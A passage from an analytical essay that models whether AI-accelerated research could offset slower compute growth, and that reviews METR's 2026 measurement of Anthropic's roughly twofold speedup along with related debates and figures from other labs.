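This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so labour can partly replace compute. Doubling both doubles the pace of software progress. If experiment compute stays the same, a 1.9-fold speedup requires:

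labour uplift = 1.9^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.2

An uplift of 3.2 means that everyone at the company does everything 3.2 times as fast, including thinking, writing and holding meetings. This is worth more than having 3.2 times as many people. Kwa (2026), using the same exponents, finds that a twofold speedup needs an uplift of about 3.5, which he thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, and he finds quite different ones somewhat plausible. The company would need an uplift of 2.5 if labour's exponent were 0.7, and 8.4 if it were 0.3. He also trusts the rule only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

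Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms, compared with 44% at the illustrative rates. With his split, a compute slowdown matters less, and offsetting it takes a speedup of only 1.35 and an uplift of about 1.7. The result therefore depends about as much on software's share of past progress as on the exponents.

### What it takes to double overall progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who made the biological-anchors forecast and now works at METR, considered a larger change. METR had reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and Cotra estimated how much faster the company's researchers must be working if AI is responsible.

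Cotra measures overall progress as growth in effective compute. AI that speeds up research doesn't increase the part of that growth that comes from larger training runs, so software progress has to more than double for the total to double. Cotra estimates that software progress would need to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is 2.5 if software accounts for two thirds of progress and 3 if it accounts for half. At the illustrative rates, it is 3.3.

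She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which makes the required uplift the square of the speedup. She uses speedups of 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain:

labour uplift = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9

That would be enough only at the start. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to compensate. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Greenblatt estimates, using his own exponents, that doubling overall progress takes an initial uplift of about 5.3. He thinks the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8.

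Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute doesn't grow faster than before. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. If Anthropic did so in proportion to the uplift, AI would account for less than half of its acceleration. By Greenblatt's rule, a 2.5-fold speedup takes 5.3 times the labour with no extra compute, but only 2.5 times the labour with 2.5 times the compute. A compute slowdown would make it much harder to speed up research by adding both labour and compute.

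Doubling overall progress takes a bigger speedup in software research than offsetting slower compute growth does. Suppose a developer has doubled its progress by running software research 3.3 times as fast, and its compute growth then falls to 1.5-fold. Its effective compute would still grow 1.6 times as fast as on the old trend. How long this lasted would depend on whether the speedup kept growing.

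### Why the uplift has to keep growing

An uplift of 3.2 offsets the slowdown only on the day it starts. A year later, the developer has 1.5 times as much experiment compute as before, when it would have had four times as much. To keep software progress at even its old pace, the uplift has to grow each year by:

(4 / 1.5)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 2.2-fold

Harder ideas add more to this. Suppose research effort has to grow in proportion to software, which is the case where the returns to research, r, are 1. That fits the illustrative rates if research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^0.55 × 4^0.45 is about 3. If software now improves eightfold a year instead of threefold, research effort has to grow eightfold too. This raises the uplift by a further:

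(8 / 3)^(1/0.55) ≈ 5.9-fold

Together, the two effects require the uplift to grow about 13-fold a year. Starting from 3.2, it would need to reach 42 after one year and more than 500 after two. If staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, the same rates of software and compute growth would imply higher returns to research, so the uplift would need to grow about ninefold a year.

The next table repeats the calculation for other slowdowns from fourfold growth.

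| Compute growth after the slowdown | Research speedup needed | Labour uplift at first | Labour uplift a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 2.6-fold a year | 1.4 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 2-fold a year | 1.6 | 2.4 | 15 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 1.9 | 3.2 | 42 |
| No growth | 2.3 | 4.4 | 170 |

The two largest figures are outside the range where Greenblatt trusts his rule, so they are only a sign that the requirement becomes very large. A mild slowdown is much easier to offset. If a developer's compute growth fell only to 2.6-fold a year, the latest growth rate for the world's stock of compute, an uplift of less than 6 would be enough after a year.

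With no uplift, software progress would gradually fall from threefold to about 1.9-fold a year, and effective compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of 12-fold. Progress that took two years at the old rate would then take 4.7 years. The earlier figure of 3.3 years is based on software progress continuing at threefold a year.

### If labour is a poor substitute for experiments

The required uplift is larger if labour and experiment compute are complements. The ceiling on what labour alone can achieve then rises only as fast as experiment compute, or 1.5-fold a year here, while the research effort needed rises eightfold, so eventually no uplift is enough. This table gives labour and compute equal weight at the start:

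| Elasticity of substitution | Labour uplift needed at first | When no uplift is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 3.9 | After about 20 months |
| 0.71 | 4.5 | After about 8 months |
| 0.5 | 18 | After less than two weeks |

At first, the top two cases look much like Greenblatt's rule, so a developer that easily offset the first few months of a slowdown would have learned little about whether it could offset the second year. If the elasticity is close to zero, as Whitfill and Wu found when they counted only experiments near the size of the largest training runs, extra labour can't offset the slowdown even at the start.

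Reducing the compute each experiment needs could remove the ceiling, as Davidson argues, provided useful experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models. Eightfold software progress and 1.5-fold compute growth would then let a developer run 12 times as many experiments each year, more than the eightfold growth in research effort it needs.

### A single jump in productivity

Suppose AI makes researchers 3.2 times as fast and then stops improving as a research tool. Software progress jumps to 1.9 times its old pace, but the extra speed fades as ideas get harder to find. If r is 1, software ends up 1.9 times as efficient as it would have been without the speedup, and the advantage stops growing. That gain would offset about five months of the full shortfall, in which effective compute grows 2.9-fold a year instead of 12-fold. An eightfold initial speedup in software progress, Davidson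 and Houlden's median for full automation, would offset about a year and a half.

Automated researchers could do better than this through the software feedback loop. How much better depends on how much research labour each doubling of software efficiency adds. If each doubling only doubles the number of automated researchers the same chips can run, Greenblatt's rule implies that software progress would eventually settle at about 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 3.7-fold a year, which is faster than without automation but still far below the old trend.

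The outcome changes completely if the copies also become much better researchers. The tipping point is where each doubling of software multiplies useful research labour by:

2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5

Above the tipping point, software progress accelerates even if compute doesn't grow at all, and the slowdown in compute growth eventually stops mattering. Eth and Davidson think that counting improvements in capability might double the returns to research, which here would mean about four times the labour for each doubling of software. This is just above the tipping point, so a modest error in their estimate or in Greenblatt's exponents could mean the true value is below it.

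## What has been measured inside AI companies so far

The best measurement of how much AI progress has sped up comes from Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had found no significant speedup in its own progress. OpenAI has published detailed figures on how well agents do individual tasks, but these don't measure how fast the company as a whole is progressing. Compute was growing fast at all three companies, so nobody has yet measured how much AI helps research when chips are scarce.

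### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team mostly used to analyse the data.

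The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The change is hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for these models and did not test them itself.

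People still directed the research, so the speedup came from partial automation. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is less surprising at a company whose compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, a rate estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The finding does not predict what would happen if that growth stopped.

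### How firm the factor of two is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it leaves out the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. The bigger the gap in difficulty between the hardest tasks and the rest, the more a model has improved when it starts to solve the hardest ones. Under different assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's models now solve most of the tasks in many of its benchmarks, so the index increasingly depends on the few hard ones that remain.

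The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the rise since October 2025 isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to give the 1.4 less weight.

A slow period before October 2025 could also exaggerate the change. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year on an index, but gains only 8 a year during the comparison period and 15 a year afterward. Its progress is then 1.9 times as fast as in the comparison period but only 1.5 times as fast as normal.

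Most of METR's team concluded from the index and their other evidence, including some they couldn't publish, that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's estimates were similar. In a report published in August, the company described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

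Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at this factor of two. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

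### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding that no bottleneck is in sight, the part of the assessment that bears most directly on whether compute limits research.

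Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. METR adds that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have helped settle the later dispute over whether AI or extra research compute caused the speedup.

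### Staff reports of a twelvefold uplift

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls in October, they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the best internal model made them. The average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

An average like this can be very different from most people's votes. If nine people choose 3 and one chooses 93, the average is 12. People who find AI most useful may also be more likely to vote.

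It is also hard to judge the value of work that nobody would have done without AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Suppose a researcher used to test the two most promising ideas each week and now tests ten. That feels like a fivefold gain. But if each of the eight added ideas is only a quarter as likely to work, the week produces as many successes as four good ideas would:

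2 + 8 × ¼ = 4

The real gain is then twofold. Counts of output also overstate the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR (2026) had already found, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

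Still, the poll result isn't absurd. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra experiment compute, a twelvefold labour uplift would speed up software progress by:

12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times

At the illustrative growth rates, where software supplies 44% of progress, overall progress would be about 2.3 times as fast. That is somewhat more than METR measured, and the difference could be because new ideas are getting harder to find. Cotra accounts for this and estimates an uplift of about 10.

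A randomised trial avoids the problems of self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

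The trial compared two models, so it did not measure how much either speeds people up compared with working without AI. But if Fable 5 made people 12 times as fast at this task, Opus 4.6 would already have made them 6.7 times as fast. That is more than the fourfold uplift that Anthropic reported for Mythos in April, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely to be real. The newest internal model may be much better than Fable 5. Results may also differ on other tasks, since making a script faster suits AI unusually well because anyone can time the result immediately.

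### Whether AI or research compute deserves the credit

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring had probably mattered most.

On 28 November, Tadepalli replied that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute, which a company has good reason to expand when AI makes its researchers more productive. He calculated the effect using Greenblatt's rule, in which the exponents are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute.

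Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive. By this rule, the value of one more chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute. That ratio has now risen K-fold, so another chip is worth more than it costs. The company keeps adding chips until the old ratio returns, which happens when research compute has also grown K-fold:

software progress = K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour accounts for 55% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for everything else.

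Remarks by Anthropic's staff suggest that they are running more experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the reply, repeats several remarks that Tadepalli relies on. One researcher says people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another says the team tries many more experiments at once. A third reports being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Demand for research compute therefore probably rose, but the remarks don't show how much compute Anthropic added.

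The calculation depends on the assumption that each extra chip costs the same as the last. In practice a company has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers, and either way each extra chip costs more than the last. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute contracts in the third quarter, when it also fell into a loss, suggest that extra chips were not cheap. The table extends Tadepalli's calculation to rising costs. The middle column assumes that AI makes researchers five times as productive.

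| Rise in the cost of an extra chip each time research compute doubles | Growth in research compute | AI's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 55% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 72% |
| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 78% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 81% |
| 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 85% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's result that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. METR attributes 20% of the acceleration to other causes, so even then AI would account for only about 65% of the total acceleration. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

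Tadepalli also considers whether labour might matter much more than Greenblatt's exponents imply. A labour exponent of 0.9 would be consistent with METR's figure, but he finds an exponent that high implausible because developers spend less on staff than on research compute. He would also be "shocked" if the explanation were that Anthropic had been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to have an 80% share, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best reallocation after a full year.

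Anthropic's spending allows a rough check, and it favours METR. The company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $6 billion in the first half of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are nine months apart:

actual growth in nine months = 12 / 4.1 ≈ 2.9-fold

growth at the usual fourfold a year = 4^0.75 ≈ 2.8-fold

Research compute was therefore growing at about the same rate as the company's total compute spending over the previous few years. If labour and compute had contributed to a 2.5-fold research speedup in the way Tadepalli describes, research compute should have reached 2.5 times its trend level, growing about sevenfold in those nine months. It grew far less than that. But the spending figures are estimates, a dollar doesn't always buy the same number of chips, and research compute may have grown more slowly than the total before 2025. Anthropic may also have added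 most of the extra compute after June.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, the speedup would not have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with all of it. Tadepalli considers this a possible reading of METR's figure. But his question is more relevant to a company facing a compute slowdown, because that company would have the AI without the extra chips.

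### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

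Like Anthropic's August estimate, this is a company's account of its own work, and no outside team has published a similar assessment of it. It still shows that widespread use of AI doesn't necessarily speed up progress, since AI was doing a lot of the work at both companies but only Anthropic's index accelerated. Anthropic may use AI for more important research, or part of its acceleration may have had other causes.

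A few weeks later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is partial automation.

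His statement is weaker evidence than the October figures because he made it in an interview and gave no measurement. The two are also compatible, because AI could have become a major contributor while progress stayed on trend if ideas were getting harder to find at the same time. The situation could also have changed. Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn, although frequent releases don't by themselves mean faster progress, because a company can release the same improvement in one large step or several small ones.

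The 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher that Naam cites is the closest thing OpenAI has to a company-wide measure. Anthropic researchers, by contrast, describe trying ten ideas at once. OpenAI may have had less spare compute for experiments, or Anthropic's researchers may have been describing their busiest weeks. Counting experiments per researcher at Anthropic, and measuring the compute those experiments used, would test Tadepalli's argument directly.

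### Compared with what a slowdown would demand

METR's figure is for overall progress, while the 1.9-fold speedup needed to offset a slowdown from fourfold to 1.5-fold compute growth is for software alone. At the illustrative rates, where software supplies 44% of progress, and with METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the conversion is:

research speedup from AI = 1 + 0.8 × (overall speedup − 1) / 0.44

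| Estimate of Anthropic's overall speedup | Research speedup from AI | Enough to offset the slowdown at first? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | No |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.7 | Not quite |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.6 | Yes |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 4.3 | Yes |

By METR's main estimate, Anthropic's software progress is already fast enough to offset the start of such a slowdown. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt thinks, the margin is wider, because the company would need only a 1.35x speedup and has about 2.1x.

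Tadepalli's argument would remove that margin. If labour and research compute both grew 2.6-fold, the same help from AI without the extra chips would have produced a speedup of:

2.6^0.55 ≈ 1.7

That is a little less than the 1.9 needed. The accounts suggest that Anthropic's research compute grew less than this, so the true figure would be between 1.7 and 2.6.

Everything in this comparison comes from a period in which Anthropic's compute was growing about fourfold a year. That growth was part of the normal pace as well as the faster one, so it does not explain the acceleration, but the acceleration may still depend on it. A year after growth fell to 1.5-fold, the company would have only three eighths of the experiment compute it would otherwise have had. By Greenblatt's rule, with the same researchers and the same AI, software progress would then be slower by a factor of:

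(1.5 / 4)^0.45 ≈ 0.64

A speedup of 2.6 would fall to about 1.7, again less than the 1.9 needed. To prevent this, the labour uplift would have to keep rising, by about 13-fold a year in the previous section's calculation. The only evidence of how fast it rises is weak and comes from staff, who reported an uplift of about fourfold in April and twelvefold in October. If that pace continued, the uplift would grow ninefold a year, not far short of the 13-fold needed. But the two figures come from different surveys, and the models behind the increase were trained and run on a rapidly growing supply of chips. With fewer new chips, the models would probably improve more slowly, and the uplift would rise more slowly too.
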